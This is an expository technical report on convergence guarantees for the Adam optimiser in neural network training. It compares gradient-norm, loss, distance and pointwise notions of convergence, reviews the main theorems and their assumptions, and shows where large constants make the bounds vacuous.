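# Convergence guarantees for Adam on nonconvex training losses: what bounds on the final parameters establish and where they stop

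## What does Adam compute, and what can "converge" mean for it?

Adam, short for adaptive moment estimation, is an algorithm for training neural networks. Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed it in *Adam* as a computationally efficient way to minimise functions with noisy gradients, and it has become the usual choice for large models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the disclosed optimisers of prominent large language models. All are variants of Adam, its extension AdamW, or a newer method called Muon, and the models using Muon still train some of their parameters with AdamW.

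Adam's convergence theory consists of proofs about where the algorithm ends up if it runs for long enough. The theory is harder to read than it should be, mainly because "Adam converges" can mean at least four things. In one common sense, it means that the gradient of the loss was nearly zero at some point in the run. Proving this does not show that the final parameters are good, or even that they settled.

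### Training as minimisation

A neural network's parameters are a long vector θ of adjustable numbers. The function ℓ(θ, x) measures how badly the network does on a training example x. The training loss F(θ) is the average of ℓ(θ, x) over the training data, and training is the search for a θ that makes F small.

The gradient ∇F(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of F, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which F rises fastest, so the simplest method, gradient descent, steps the other way: θ_n = θ_{n−1} − γ_n ∇F(θ_{n−1}), where the learning rate γ_n sets the length of the step. One exact gradient costs a pass through the whole dataset. Training programs therefore draw a mini-batch of M examples X_{n,1}, …, X_{n,M} at each step and average over those alone:

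g_n = (1/M) · [∇ℓ(θ_{n−1}, X_{n,1}) + … + ∇ℓ(θ_{n−1}, X_{n,M})]

If the draws are independent, g_n is an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning that its expected value, given the current parameters, is ∇F(θ_{n−1}). Its variance falls in proportion to 1/M. Using g_n in place of ∇F in gradient descent gives stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most theorems assume unbiasedness, but common practice departs from it slightly. Training programs usually shuffle the data and work through it without replacement, so later batches in a pass depend on earlier ones. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves separate theorems for sampling with and without replacement.

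### The update rule

Adam does not step along g_n directly. It starts from m_0 = v_0 = 0 and at step n computes, separately for every parameter,

m_n = β1 · m_{n−1} + (1 − β1) · g_n

v_n = β2 · v_{n−1} + (1 − β2) · g_n²

m̂_n = m_n / (1 − β1^n) and v̂_n = v_n / (1 − β2^n)

θ_n = θ_{n−1} − γ_n · m̂_n / (√v̂_n + ε)

Kingma and Ba suggest γ = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Developers of large language models more often set β2 to 0.95.

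Adam's m_n, usually called momentum, is a running average of past gradients. With β1 = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago has about 35% of the weight of the current one, so m_n smooths out noise over roughly ten steps. The second moment, v_n, is a running average of squared gradients, and with β2 = 0.999 it averages over about a thousand steps. Because both averages start at zero, the weights in m_n add up to 1 − β1^n instead of 1, and those in v_n add up to 1 − β2^n. Adam therefore divides each average by the sum of its weights. This bias correction matters early in a run, and its effect then fades.

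The constant ε prevents division by zero. Its place in the formula varies between papers, which makes their constants harder to compare. Kingma and Ba add ε after taking the square root. *Convergence of Adam for Non-convex Objectives* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds it before, as √(v_n + ε), so setting ε to 10⁻⁸ keeps the denominator at least 10⁻⁴ rather than 10⁻⁸.

The division by √v̂_n is what sets Adam apart from SGD with momentum, and two steps for a single parameter are enough to see its effect. Take β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, and let the first gradient be g_1. Then m_1 = 0.1·g_1 and v_1 = 0.001·g_1². Bias correction divides these by 0.1 and by 0.001, which leaves m̂_1 = g_1 and v̂_1 = g_1². The step is

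−γ · g_1 / (|g_1| + ε),

which is −γ or +γ almost exactly, whatever the size of g_1. Only a gradient not much larger than ε itself makes the first step noticeably shorter. At the second step the corrected averages are

m̂_2 = (0.09·g_1 + 0.1·g_2) / 0.19 ≈ 0.474·g_1 + 0.526·g_2

v̂_2 = (0.000999·g_1² + 0.001·g_2²) / 0.001999 ≈ 0.4998·g_1² + 0.5002·g_2²

so both gradients count about equally. A few values show what follows (SGD here has the same γ and no momentum):

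| g_1, g_2 | Adam, step 1 | Adam, step 2 | SGD, step 1 | SGD, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | −γ | −0.93γ | −4γ | −2γ |
| 0.004, 0.002 | −γ | −0.93γ | −0.004γ | −0.002γ |
| 4, 40 | −γ | −0.81γ | −4γ | −40γ |
| 4, −4 | −γ | +0.05γ | −4γ | +4γ |

Multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged, apart from the effect of ε. The steps get shorter when successive gradients differ, as in the last row.

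It is tempting to conclude that Adam never moves a parameter by more than γ, and for typical gradients this is roughly right. Kingma and Ba put the ceiling at γ(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), about 3.2γ with their settings, for a parameter whose gradient has been zero for a long time and suddenly is not. The true worst case is a little worse. Suppose that, late in a run, a gradient that had been near zero grows by 11% at every step (a factor of β2/β1) for a few dozen steps. Momentum follows the growth, the second moment lags behind, and the step reaches about 7.3γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that is the maximum, and the general formula for it is

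γ · (1 − β1) / √((1 − β2)(1 − β1²/β2)).

The formula makes sense only when β1² < β2. Many theorems about Adam assume the same condition, often written β1 < √β2.

This report also refers to two relatives of Adam. RMSprop is Adam with β1 = 0 and, in its usual form, no bias correction. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which adds to Adam's update by shrinking every parameter by a small fraction at each step. This shrinkage is not divided by √v̂_n.

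### The shape of the loss

What one can prove about an optimiser depends on what one assumes about F. Most of the theory uses a handful of terms.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Wherever a convex loss has zero gradient, its value is the lowest possible. A loss is nonconvex if at least one such line runs below the graph somewhere.

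F is smooth with constant L if moving the parameters changes its gradient by at most L times the distance moved: ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. The gradient at a point then also gives information about F nearby, and nearly every proof starts by assuming smoothness.

A critical point is a parameter vector at which ∇F is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

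Strong convexity is a good deal more than convexity. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, show that a differentiable F that is strongly convex with constant c > 0 satisfies, for all x and y,

F(y) ≥ F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩ + (c/2)‖y − x‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. In words, F rises above each of its tangent planes at least as fast as a fixed quadratic bowl. Such a function has exactly one minimiser θ*. Linear least squares is strongly convex when the data determine the coefficients uniquely, and not otherwise.

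Neural network training losses are not strongly convex, and Dereich and colleagues remark that in nearly all cases they are not even convex. Strong convexity fails because swapping two hidden units of a layer, together with their weights, changes the parameter vector but not the function that the network computes. If the two units differ at a minimiser, swapping them gives a second minimiser, whereas a strongly convex function has at most one.

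### Four things a theorem can guarantee

The weakest common result is a gradient-norm guarantee, which bounds the gradient at some step of a run of T steps. It typically bounds the smallest value of E‖∇F(θ_k)‖² over k = 1, …, T, where E is the expected value over the random choice of batches. Some papers instead bound the average over the steps, or the value at a step picked at random. Zhang and colleagues prove that if β2 is large enough for the problem, and if every mini-batch gradient vanishes wherever ∇F does, the smallest expected gradient norm falls at least as fast as log T/√T, up to a constant.

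A guarantee that the gradient is small "at some step" does not establish that it is small at the last step. *Stability and convergence analysis of AdaGrad for non-convex optimization* (2024), which deals with a predecessor of Adam, points out that people typically run an algorithm once and keep the last parameters. He and colleagues give the example of a sequence that alternates between 1 and 0. Its average tends to 1/2 and its minimum is 0, but the sequence itself does not converge. They also prove that the gradient at Adam's last step tends to zero under stronger conditions. All stochastic gradients must be bounded, and β2 must move towards 1 during the run, whereas in practice it is usually fixed.

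Someone who trains a network cares more directly about the excess loss, which is F(θ_T) minus the lowest value of F. He and colleagues bound the expected excess loss at the last step by a constant times 1/T, provided that the learning rate shrinks like 1/n, β2 approaches 1 fast enough, and F satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. This inequality requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a constant times the excess loss everywhere. It does not require convexity, but it forces every critical point to be a global minimum, so it excludes much of what makes nonconvex losses hard to minimize.

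A bound on the parameter error instead limits the distance ‖θ_n − θ*‖ between the parameters after n steps and a target specified in advance. Dereich and colleagues prove such a bound for strongly convex losses and contrast it with results about the minimum or average over a run. A bound on the loss does not easily give a bound on this distance. Even for smooth convex functions, gradient descent can approach the minimiser arbitrarily slowly, according to a theorem of Nesterov cited in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

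Lastly, a theorem can establish that the whole sequence θ_1, θ_2, … converges to one point, without identifying that point in advance. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) proves this for Adam with exact, full-batch gradients on fully connected networks with analytic activation functions (functions that equal their power series near every point). The parameters converge to a critical point if they stay bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. Ibragimov and Jentzen call this strong convergence and reserve "weak" for statements about gradients or loss values. The theorem does not establish which critical point the run will reach, or whether it is a minimum.

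Kingma and Ba's original theorem bounds a different quantity, the regret, which is the total amount by which Adam's losses over T steps exceed those of the best fixed parameters. The theorem covers only convex losses. Reddi and colleagues later found a flaw in the proof, as He and colleagues recount.

With mini-batches the parameters are random, so "converge" can mean more than one thing. A quantity can tend to zero almost surely, meaning with probability 1, or in mean square, meaning that the expected value of its square tends to zero. Neither implies the other. Suppose the gradient norm at step k is 1 with probability 1/k and otherwise 0, independently from step to step. Its mean square is 1/k, which tends to zero, but in almost every run the norm equals 1 infinitely often. Now suppose the norm is k with probability 1/k² and otherwise 0. In almost every run only finitely many values are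 nonzero, but the mean square stays at 1. For a single training run, the relevant results are almost-sure convergence and bounds that hold with high probability.

### The double well

One parameter is enough to separate the four guarantees. Let F(x) = (x² − 1)². The graph has two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, where the loss is 0, and a hump between them at x = 0, where the loss is 1. The derivative is F′(x) = 4x(x² − 1), which vanishes at all three points. Take x = 1 as the named target and consider five sequences of parameters:

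| Sequence | Smallest gradient norm | Excess loss | Distance to x = 1 | Converges to one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes, to the hump |
| alternates between 0 and 1/2 | 0 | 1 or 0.56 | 1 or 0.5 | no |
| alternates between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 or 0 | no |
| tends to −1 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | tends to 2 | yes |
| tends to 1 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 | yes |

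The sequence that alternates between 0 and 1/2 has a zero gradient at every other step but none of the other three properties, so a gradient-norm guarantee alone does not imply any of them. The sequence that stays at 0 is more troubling in one way, because it converges and its gradient is zero at every step, including the last, yet the loss stays as high as it was at the start.

The two alternating sequences only test the logic, because Adam's steps are too short to produce them once the learning rate has shrunk. We would ordinarily expect a full-batch run with a shrinking learning rate to settle in one valley or the other, but it can also stay at 0. If full-batch Adam starts exactly there, it computes g = 0, keeps both averages at zero and never moves. This case is fragile. At x = 0.001 the derivative is about −0.004, and with γ = 0.001 plain gradient descent would move by 0.000004, whereas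 Adam's first step takes x to 0.002. The example is therefore not evidence that Adam tends to get stuck on humps, but it does show that if a theorem concludes only "the gradient is small", ruling out that outcome takes a separate argument.

The double well also violates the standard assumption that a single L bounds the size of the second derivative everywhere, because its second derivative, 12x² − 4, grows without limit. Between −1.5 and 1.5, L = 23 works. This is one reason some proofs must first show or assume that the parameters stay in a bounded region.

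### From gradient to distance under strong convexity

Strong convexity removes most of these distinctions. If F is strongly convex with constant c and θ* is its minimiser, then for every θ

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖ / c.

For the proof, write down the strong-convexity inequality twice, once from θ to θ* and once from θ* to θ, add the two, and use ∇F(θ*) = 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does the rest:

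c‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ ⟨∇F(θ), θ − θ*⟩

⟨∇F(θ), θ − θ*⟩ ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖ · ‖θ − θ*‖

Dividing by c‖θ − θ*‖ gives the claim, which is trivial when θ = θ*. If F is also smooth with constant L, the excess loss lies between ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2L) and ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2c). *Dynamics of SGD with Stochastic Polyak Stepsizes* (2022) states both bounds.

How useful this inequality is depends on c. A gradient norm of 0.001 puts the parameters within 0.001 of the minimiser when c = 1, but only within 10 when c = 0.0001, as happens when the loss is very flat in some direction. Dereich and colleagues observe that the inequality turns a bound on the smallest gradient norm in a run into a bound on the smallest distance to the minimiser in that run, which does not bound the distance at the last step.

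On the double well, the inequality fails at x = 0, where the gradient is zero but both minimisers are 1 away. It holds inside a valley. Between 0.8 and 1.2 the second derivative is at least 3.68, so any x in that interval lies within |F′(x)|/3.68 of the minimiser at 1. Applying this bound to a training run requires already knowing that the run has entered the valley and stays there.

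## What do guarantees on the gradient norm prove for nonconvex losses?

Most convergence theorems for Adam on nonconvex losses bound the gradient norm, and most of their proofs follow the same plan. They show that each step lowers the loss, on average, in proportion to the squared gradient norm, apart from some error. The loss has a lowest value, so the total decrease over a run is limited, and the gradient cannot be large at every step. This argument takes a few lines for SGD but is harder for Adam, because Adam divides the noisy gradient by a quantity that contains the same noise.

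### The argument for SGD

If F is smooth with constant L, then for all x and y

F(y) ≤ F(x) + ⟨∇F(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

This is the descent inequality. Its last term limits how far F can rise above its tangent plane at x.

Now let x be θ_{n−1} and y the result of one SGD step. Suppose that single-example gradients have variance at most σ² around ∇F, so that the average over M independent examples has variance at most σ²/M. For a learning rate γ ≤ 1/L, taking the expectation over the batch gives

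E[F(θ_n)] ≤ F(θ_{n−1}) − (γ/2)‖∇F(θ_{n−1})‖² + Lγ²σ²/(2M).

Write Δ for the gap between F(θ_0) and the lowest value of F. Adding up T of these inequalities and rearranging gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇F(θ_k)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + Lγσ²/M, with k running from 0 to T − 1.

A small γ makes progress slow, and a large γ lets in more noise. With the best compromise the right-hand side is at most

2LΔ/T + 2σ√(2LΔ/(MT)).

In a long run, the noise term dominates, so the squared gradient norm falls like 1/√T and the norm like T^(−1/4). Reducing the gradient norm to a target *a* takes on the order of *a*^(−4) steps, so halving the target takes sixteen times as many steps.

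Batch size M enters the noise term only through MT, the number of examples processed. Doubling the batch therefore halves the number of steps needed for the same noise term, but the number of examples stays the same. Once M exceeds about 2σ²T/(LΔ), the term 2LΔ/T is larger than the noise term and bigger batches barely help.

### Adam's noisy denominator

For now, we assume β1 = 0 and consider a single parameter. Let G be the true partial derivative of F, g its mini-batch estimate, and v the second moment after the current step. If we leave out ε, Adam's descent inequality contains E[G·g/√v] where SGD's contained G².

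If v depended only on earlier gradients, it would be known at the start of the step, and the expectation would be G²/√v. *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (Zhu and Huang, 2026) analyses such an algorithm, whose denominator lags by one step. The paper's descent proof is hardly longer than the one for SGD.

Adam's v, however, includes (1 − β2)g², so an unusually large gradient also increases the denominator it is divided by. Suppose g is 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The true derivative is 0.1, so the parameter should decrease. With β2 = 0, Adam uses only the sign of g and on average moves the parameter by 0.8γ in the wrong direction. With β2 = 0.999, if v starts the step at 10.9, the mean of g², the average step has the right direction and is only about 4% too short. E[g/√v] is then about 0.0289, compared with 0.0303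 for a denominator fixed at √10.9.

The usual repair makes use of this. Défossez, Bottou and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad*, introduce a substitute ṽ, in which the expected value of g² replaces the current g²:

ṽ = β2 · v_{n−1} + (1 − β2) · E[g²].

The substitute is independent of the current noise, so E[G·g/√ṽ] is exactly G²/√ṽ. What remains is the error from using ṽ in place of v. The two differ only by (1 − β2)(E[g²] − g²), which is small when β2 is close to 1. If no noisy gradient entry ever exceeds R in size, the result, rescaled to the v_n used here, is

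E[G·g/√v] ≥ G²/(2√ṽ) − 2R√(1 − β2) · E[g²/v].

Half of the desired decrease survives. The price is a multiple of g²/v, the square of the normalised step.

The proof then has to bound the sum of g²/v over the run. Jin, Liang and Zou (2026), in *Why Adam Can Beat SGD*, show the main idea with an elementary inequality for nonnegative numbers a_t and a positive a_0:

Σ a_t / (a_0 + a_1 + … + a_t) ≤ ln(1 + (a_1 + … + a_T)/a_0).

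Each term on the left is at most the increase in the logarithm of the running total at that step. With a_t = g_t² and β2 = 1 − 1/T, old gradients decay so slowly that the second-moment estimate v is roughly the running total divided by T, and the summed errors, including the factor 1 − β2, grow only logarithmically. If β2 stays fixed as T grows, old gradients drop out of v, g²/v adds about 1 at every step, and the average error does not shrink to zero. This is why many theorems make β2 depend on T.

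### What momentum adds

With β1 > 0, the numerator also contains old gradients, which causes two further errors. First, a gradient from l steps ago estimates ∇F at the parameters of that time, and the parameters have since changed. The proof uses smoothness to bound this error. Second, v now contains all the recent gradients in the numerator, so the proof has to replace several terms of v with their expected values.

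*A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) reproduces the resulting inequality from the proof by Défossez and colleagues. In it, the squared normalised gradient from l steps ago has a weight proportional to (β1/β2)^l · √(l + 1). The factor β1^l comes from momentum. The factor β2^(−l) arises because v can shrink by a factor of up to β2^l in l steps, which makes an old gradient larger relative to the current denominator. The weights have a finite sum only if β1 < β2, which the theorem assumes.

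Other proofs handle momentum differently. Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients*, follow the shifted sequence z_n = (θ_n − β1θ_{n−1})/(1 − β1). With a constant denominator, z_n would move exactly like SGD without momentum, so the proof needs extra work only to handle changes in the denominator. Li, Dong and Lin (2025), in *On the O(√d/K^{1/4}) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ1 Norm*, track the squared distance between m_n and the true gradient. Each step multiplies this error by at most β1, then adds a drift term and fresh noise of at most (1 − β1)²σ². The accumulated noise settles at about (1 − β1)σ², so their proof needs β1 to approach 1 as runs get longer.

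### A representative theorem

Défossez and colleagues make the following assumptions:

- F has a lower bound and is smooth with constant L.
- The noisy gradients are unbiased and come from independent draws, and at every θ each entry is at most R − √ε in absolute value.
- γ, β1 and β2 are constant, with 0 ≤ β1 < β2 < 1, and the run has T > β1/(1 − β1) steps.

They keep the bias correction of v and drop that of m. Let d be the number of parameters and T̃ = T − β1/(1 − β1). Then

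E‖∇F(θ_τ)‖² ≤ 2RΔ/(γT̃) + C · [ (1/T̃) · ln(1 + R²/((1 − β2)ε)) − (T/T̃) · ln β2 ],

where C is the sum of

γdRL(1 − β1) / ((1 − β1/β2)(1 − β2)),

12dR²√(1 − β1) / ((1 − β1/β2)^(3/2) · √(1 − β2)),

2γ²dL²β1 / ((1 − β1/β2)(1 − β2)^(3/2)).

The bound shrinks like ln T/√T when γ is proportional to 1/√T and β2 = 1 − 1/T, but it levels off when β2 is fixed, because of the term in ln β2.

The guarantee holds at a random step τ between 0 and T − 1, drawn with probability proportional to 1 − β1^(T−τ). For β1 = 0.9 this distribution is nearly uniform, except that the last ten or so steps are less likely. Step T − 1 has about a tenth of the weight of an early step, and the final parameters θ_T are never drawn. By Markov's inequality, fewer than half of the steps, counted by weight, can have an expected squared gradient norm above twice the bound, but the theorem gives no specific guarantee for the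 end of the run.

The bound also gets worse as β1 grows, although momentum usually helps in practice. Défossez and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. Their bound depends on momentum through a factor of 1/(1 − β1), which is still a large improvement on the earlier factor of (1 − β1)^(−5) for Adam. At β1 = 0.9, these factors are 10 and 100,000.

### Weaker assumptions, 2018 to 2023

*Adaptive Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (Zaheer, Reddi and colleagues, 2018) bounds the expected squared gradient norm at a uniformly random step by a constant times 1/T + 1/M, where T is the number of steps and M is the batch size. It assumes β1 = 0 and a constant learning rate. The 1/M term does not shrink as the run gets longer, so in this analysis only larger batches can reduce it. If M grows in proportion to T, the bound falls like 1/T, but the run processes on the order of T² examples. Reaching a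 gradient norm of a therefore takes on the order of a^(−4) examples, the same as for SGD.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Adam*, object that batches as large as the number of steps are impractical. They prove that moderate batches also speed up Adam, to the same order as SGD, whose gradient norm falls like (MT)^(−1/4) for batch size M and T steps. This is harder to prove for Adam than for SGD because the batch size affects both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's update.

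The assumption of bounded gradients, on which Défossez and colleagues rely, also rules out losses as simple as F(θ) = ‖θ‖². Two papers from 2023 removed this assumption in different ways.

Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin (2023), in *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions*, prove that the gradients stay bounded during the run, with high probability, instead of assuming it. They also let the curvature grow with the gradient:

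‖∇²F(θ)‖ ≤ L_0 + L_ρ‖∇F(θ)‖^ρ, with 0 ≤ ρ < 2.

The double well F(x) = (x² − 1)² has no global smoothness constant but satisfies this condition with ρ = 1, L_0 = 21 and L_1 = 1. In exchange for the weaker smoothness condition, the theorem requires the gradient noise to be bounded, or at least to have tails as thin as a Gaussian's. It bounds the average squared gradient norm over the run by a², which takes on the order of a^(−4) steps when the noise is bounded. It allows any β2, but γ and 1 − β1 must both shrink like a².

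In *Closing the Gap Between the Upper Bound and the Lower Bound*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023) keep ordinary smoothness and assume only that the noise has finite variance. They too use a substitute denominator, and show that the resulting error is at most 5/8 of the main decrease, plus small terms and the difference between successive values of one auxiliary quantity. Over a whole run these differences nearly cancel, and the main decrease absorbs the remainder if β2 is close enough to 1. With γ of order 1/√T and 1 − β2 of order 1/T, the expected gradient norm, averaged over the run, falls like T^(−1/4) with no logarithmic factor.

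*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019), by Arjevani and colleagues, shows that no algorithm that uses only noisy gradients can improve on this order in general. For every such algorithm, there is a smooth loss with finite-variance noise on which it needs on the order of a^(−4) gradients. *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (2021) restates the bound with its constants as order LΔσ²/a⁴. SGD also achieves this order, so Adam is no worse than SGD in its dependence on a, but the guarantee gives no reason to prefer Adam. Improving on a^(−4) requires stronger assumptions and a different algorithm. Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin reach a^(−3) with a modified Adam that corrects its momentum for the movement of the parameters, provided that the loss on each single example is also smooth in their generalised sense.

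### Dimension, and which norm to measure

The bounds for Adam usually grow with d, because the logarithmic sum appears once for every parameter. Li, Dong and Lin argue that part of this growth comes from the choice of norm. They prove for AdamW, and for Adam as a special case, that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, satisfies on average over T steps

E‖∇F‖_1 ≤ 8√d · (σ²LΔ)^(1/4) / T^(1/4) + 30√(dLΔ/T),

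as long as σ² is not too small. The ℓ1 norm is never more than √d times the Euclidean norm, and it comes close when the entries have similar sizes. In their training runs of ResNet-50 on two image datasets and of GPT-2 on text, the ratio of the two norms was indeed of order √d. Dividing by √d then leaves the same rate as for SGD. This is a fair comparison for gradients spread evenly over the parameters. If a few entries dominate, the two norms are close to each other and the factor √d remains.

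### Rare bad runs

A bound on an expected value allows occasional runs with much larger gradients. If the expected average of ‖∇F‖² is B, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the average stays below B/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. At 99% confidence, this bound is 100B.

Jin, Liang and Zou prove that, on smooth losses with finite-variance noise, Adam's bound grows more slowly than SGD's as the required confidence rises. With probability at least 1 − δ, Adam's average squared gradient norm over T steps is at most of order 1/√(δT), up to logarithmic factors. For SGD with a constant learning rate, they construct losses on which the average reaches order 1/(δ√T) with probability at least δ. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the bounds are 10/√T for Adam and 100/√T for SGD, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

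A rough calculation reproduces both exponents. Noise with variance σ² can contain a spike of size S with probability σ²/S² at each step, so a spike of size σ√(T/δ) can occur in a run with probability about δ. SGD with γ = 1/√T moves by σ/√δ on that step. On a quadratic loss with curvature L, the squared gradient jumps to L²σ²/δ and takes on the order of √T/L steps to come down, which adds about Lσ²/(δ√T) to the average over the run. Adam with β1 = 0 and β2 = 1 − 1/T moves by at most γ/√(1 − β2) = 1, however large the spike. But the spike adds σ²/δ to v, and most of that increase lasts for much of the run, so later steps are about √δ times as long as they would otherwise be.

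Jin, Cheng and colleagues use this last effect to prove that δ^(−1/2) is the best possible exponent for Adam with these settings. In their example, a rare spike inflates the denominator and leaves the parameters stuck on a slope for a constant fraction of the run. They also extend the guarantee to losses whose curvature grows with the gradient, and to noise whose second moment may grow with the loss and the gradient. The bound becomes d/√(δT) + d²/T, up to logarithms. This shows that thin-tailed noise is not necessary for the guarantee, a question Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin had left open. However, the expected average squared gradient norm can behave much worse than its value in a typical run. For curvature exponents ρ between 1 and 2, the expected value falls no faster than T^(−1/3) on some losses.

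This separation is some of the best theoretical evidence that Adam's normalisation is useful, but it depends on rare, very large gradients. Jin, Liang and Zou note that under thin-tailed noise, SGD and Adam both have bounds that grow only with powers of log(1/δ), so the separation disappears. The comparison also leaves out SGD with gradient clipping, a common remedy that caps the size of each gradient.

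### Kinks and heavy tails

Many networks use the activation function max(0, x), whose slope jumps at zero, so their losses are not smooth. For such losses, even the meaning of a small gradient is unclear. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the minimum without the gradient becoming small.

Liu (2026), in *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, uses a weaker criterion. It averages the gradient over a cloud of points centred on θ and adds a penalty of λ times their mean squared distance from θ. For |x| at x = 0.01, a cloud with 55% of its weight at 0.1 and 45% at −0.1 has an average gradient of only 0.1 and a penalty of about 0.01λ. Liu proves that this measure falls like T^(−2/13) for Adam with both bias corrections and β1 = β2, if the true gradients are bounded and the noise has finite variance. At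 that rate, reducing the measure tenfold takes about three million times as many steps, compared with ten thousand times as many for the gradient norm on smooth losses. The guarantee applies to a running average of the parameters at a random step. The proof also requires multiplying the learning rate at each step by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution, which is not done in ordinary training and which Liu names as a limitation.

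The same proof covers heavy-tailed noise, which has a finite p-th moment for some p below 2 but may have infinite variance. Liu's exponent is 2(3p − 4)/(19p − 12), which falls from 2/13 at p = 2 to zero at p = 4/3. Pang (2026), in *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, studies a version of Adam with one denominator shared by all parameters and proves an upper bound of order a^(−13/2) steps at p = 2, the same rate. Clipping the updates to a known radius improves this to a^(−7/2), the best possible order for such losses. An upper bound alone cannot establish Pang's conclusion that plain Adam is suboptimal here, since a sharper proof might close the gap.

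Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, return to the squared gradient norm. They assume that the gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power h, where 0 < h ≤ 1, and obtain the rate

(ln T / T^(h/(1+h)))^(p/(1+p)).

The condition h ≤ p − 1 excludes the most natural heavy-tailed case, in which F is smooth in the ordinary sense (h = 1) and the variance is infinite. The proof also assumes that β1 tends to zero during the run.

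Picking examples at random from a fixed, finite dataset always gives finite variance at a given θ, so the heavy-tailed case does not literally arise for the training loss F. Heavy tails can still make the constants in the guarantees large. If single-example gradients have tail index p, the largest of N is typically of order N^(1/p), and it contributes about N^(2/p−1) to their mean square. For p = 1.5 and a million examples, that is a factor of 100.

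The table compares the main results. A squared norm that falls like 1/√T, a norm that falls like T^(−1/4), and a requirement of about a^(−4) steps to reach a norm of a all describe the same rate.

| Result | Loss | Noise | Guarantee | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaheer and colleagues, β1 = 0 | smooth, bounded gradients | finite variance | expected squared norm, random step | 1/T + 1/M |
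| Défossez and colleagues | smooth | bounded noisy gradients | expected squared norm, random step | d · ln T/√T |
| Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin | curvature may grow with gradient | bounded | average squared norm, high probability | 1/(ε√T) |
| Wang and colleagues | smooth | finite variance | expected norm, average over run | T^(−1/4) |
| Li, Dong and Lin, AdamW | smooth | finite variance | expected ℓ1 norm, average over run | √d · T^(−1/4) |
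| Jin, Liang and Zou | smooth | finite variance | average squared norm, probability 1 − δ | 1/√(δT) |
| Jin, Cheng and colleagues | curvature may grow with gradient | finite second moment, may grow | average squared norm, probability 1 − δ | d/√(δT) + d²/T |
| Liu | nonsmooth, bounded gradients | finite p-th moment, p > 4/3 | expected cloud measure, averaged parameters | T^(−2/13) at p = 2 |
| Pang, shared denominator | nonsmooth, bounded gradients | finite p-th moment, p > 4/3 | expected cloud measure, averaged parameters | T^(−2/13) at p = 2 |
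| Oowada and Iiduka | gradient continuous to the power h | finite p-th moment, p ≥ 1 + h | expected squared norm | (ln T/√T)^(2/3) at h = 1, p = 2 |

### When the constants swallow the rate

A rate describes how a bound shrinks as the number of steps T grows, but not how large the bound is at a given T. For realistic networks, the bound is often not small after 50,000 steps.

The theorem of Défossez and colleagues assumes that every gradient entry is at most R in size, which already implies ‖∇F‖² ≤ dR² at every step. A useful bound must be smaller than this. With the usual settings β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the contribution of C's R² term to the bound tends to 3.8dR² as T grows. So at these settings the theorem never improves on its own assumption, for any network or length of run.

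With the recommended setting β2 = 1 − 1/T, the bound eventually shrinks. Li, Dong and Lin's 124-million-parameter GPT-2 run took 50,000 steps. For a run of that length, with R = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the same part of the bound is about 16dR², and it drops below dR² only after about 19 million steps. The number of parameters doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides. Without momentum, the figure at 50,000 steps is 0.54dR², which is barely informative.

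Other proofs avoid dependence on the dimension but introduce powers of 1/ε. A proof that uses ε as the only lower limit on Adam's denominator has to allow for steps as long as γ/ε times the gradient. Zaheer and colleagues need 1 − β2 ≤ ε²/(16R²), where R again bounds the gradient entries. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and R = 1, this limit is about 6 · 10⁻¹⁸, so β2 rounds to 1 in double precision. Zhu and Huang assume that the denominators lie between two positive numbers b and B, and require γ ≤ b²/(2LB). With b = 10⁻⁸ and B = 1, the learning rate can be at most 5 · 10⁻¹⁷/L.

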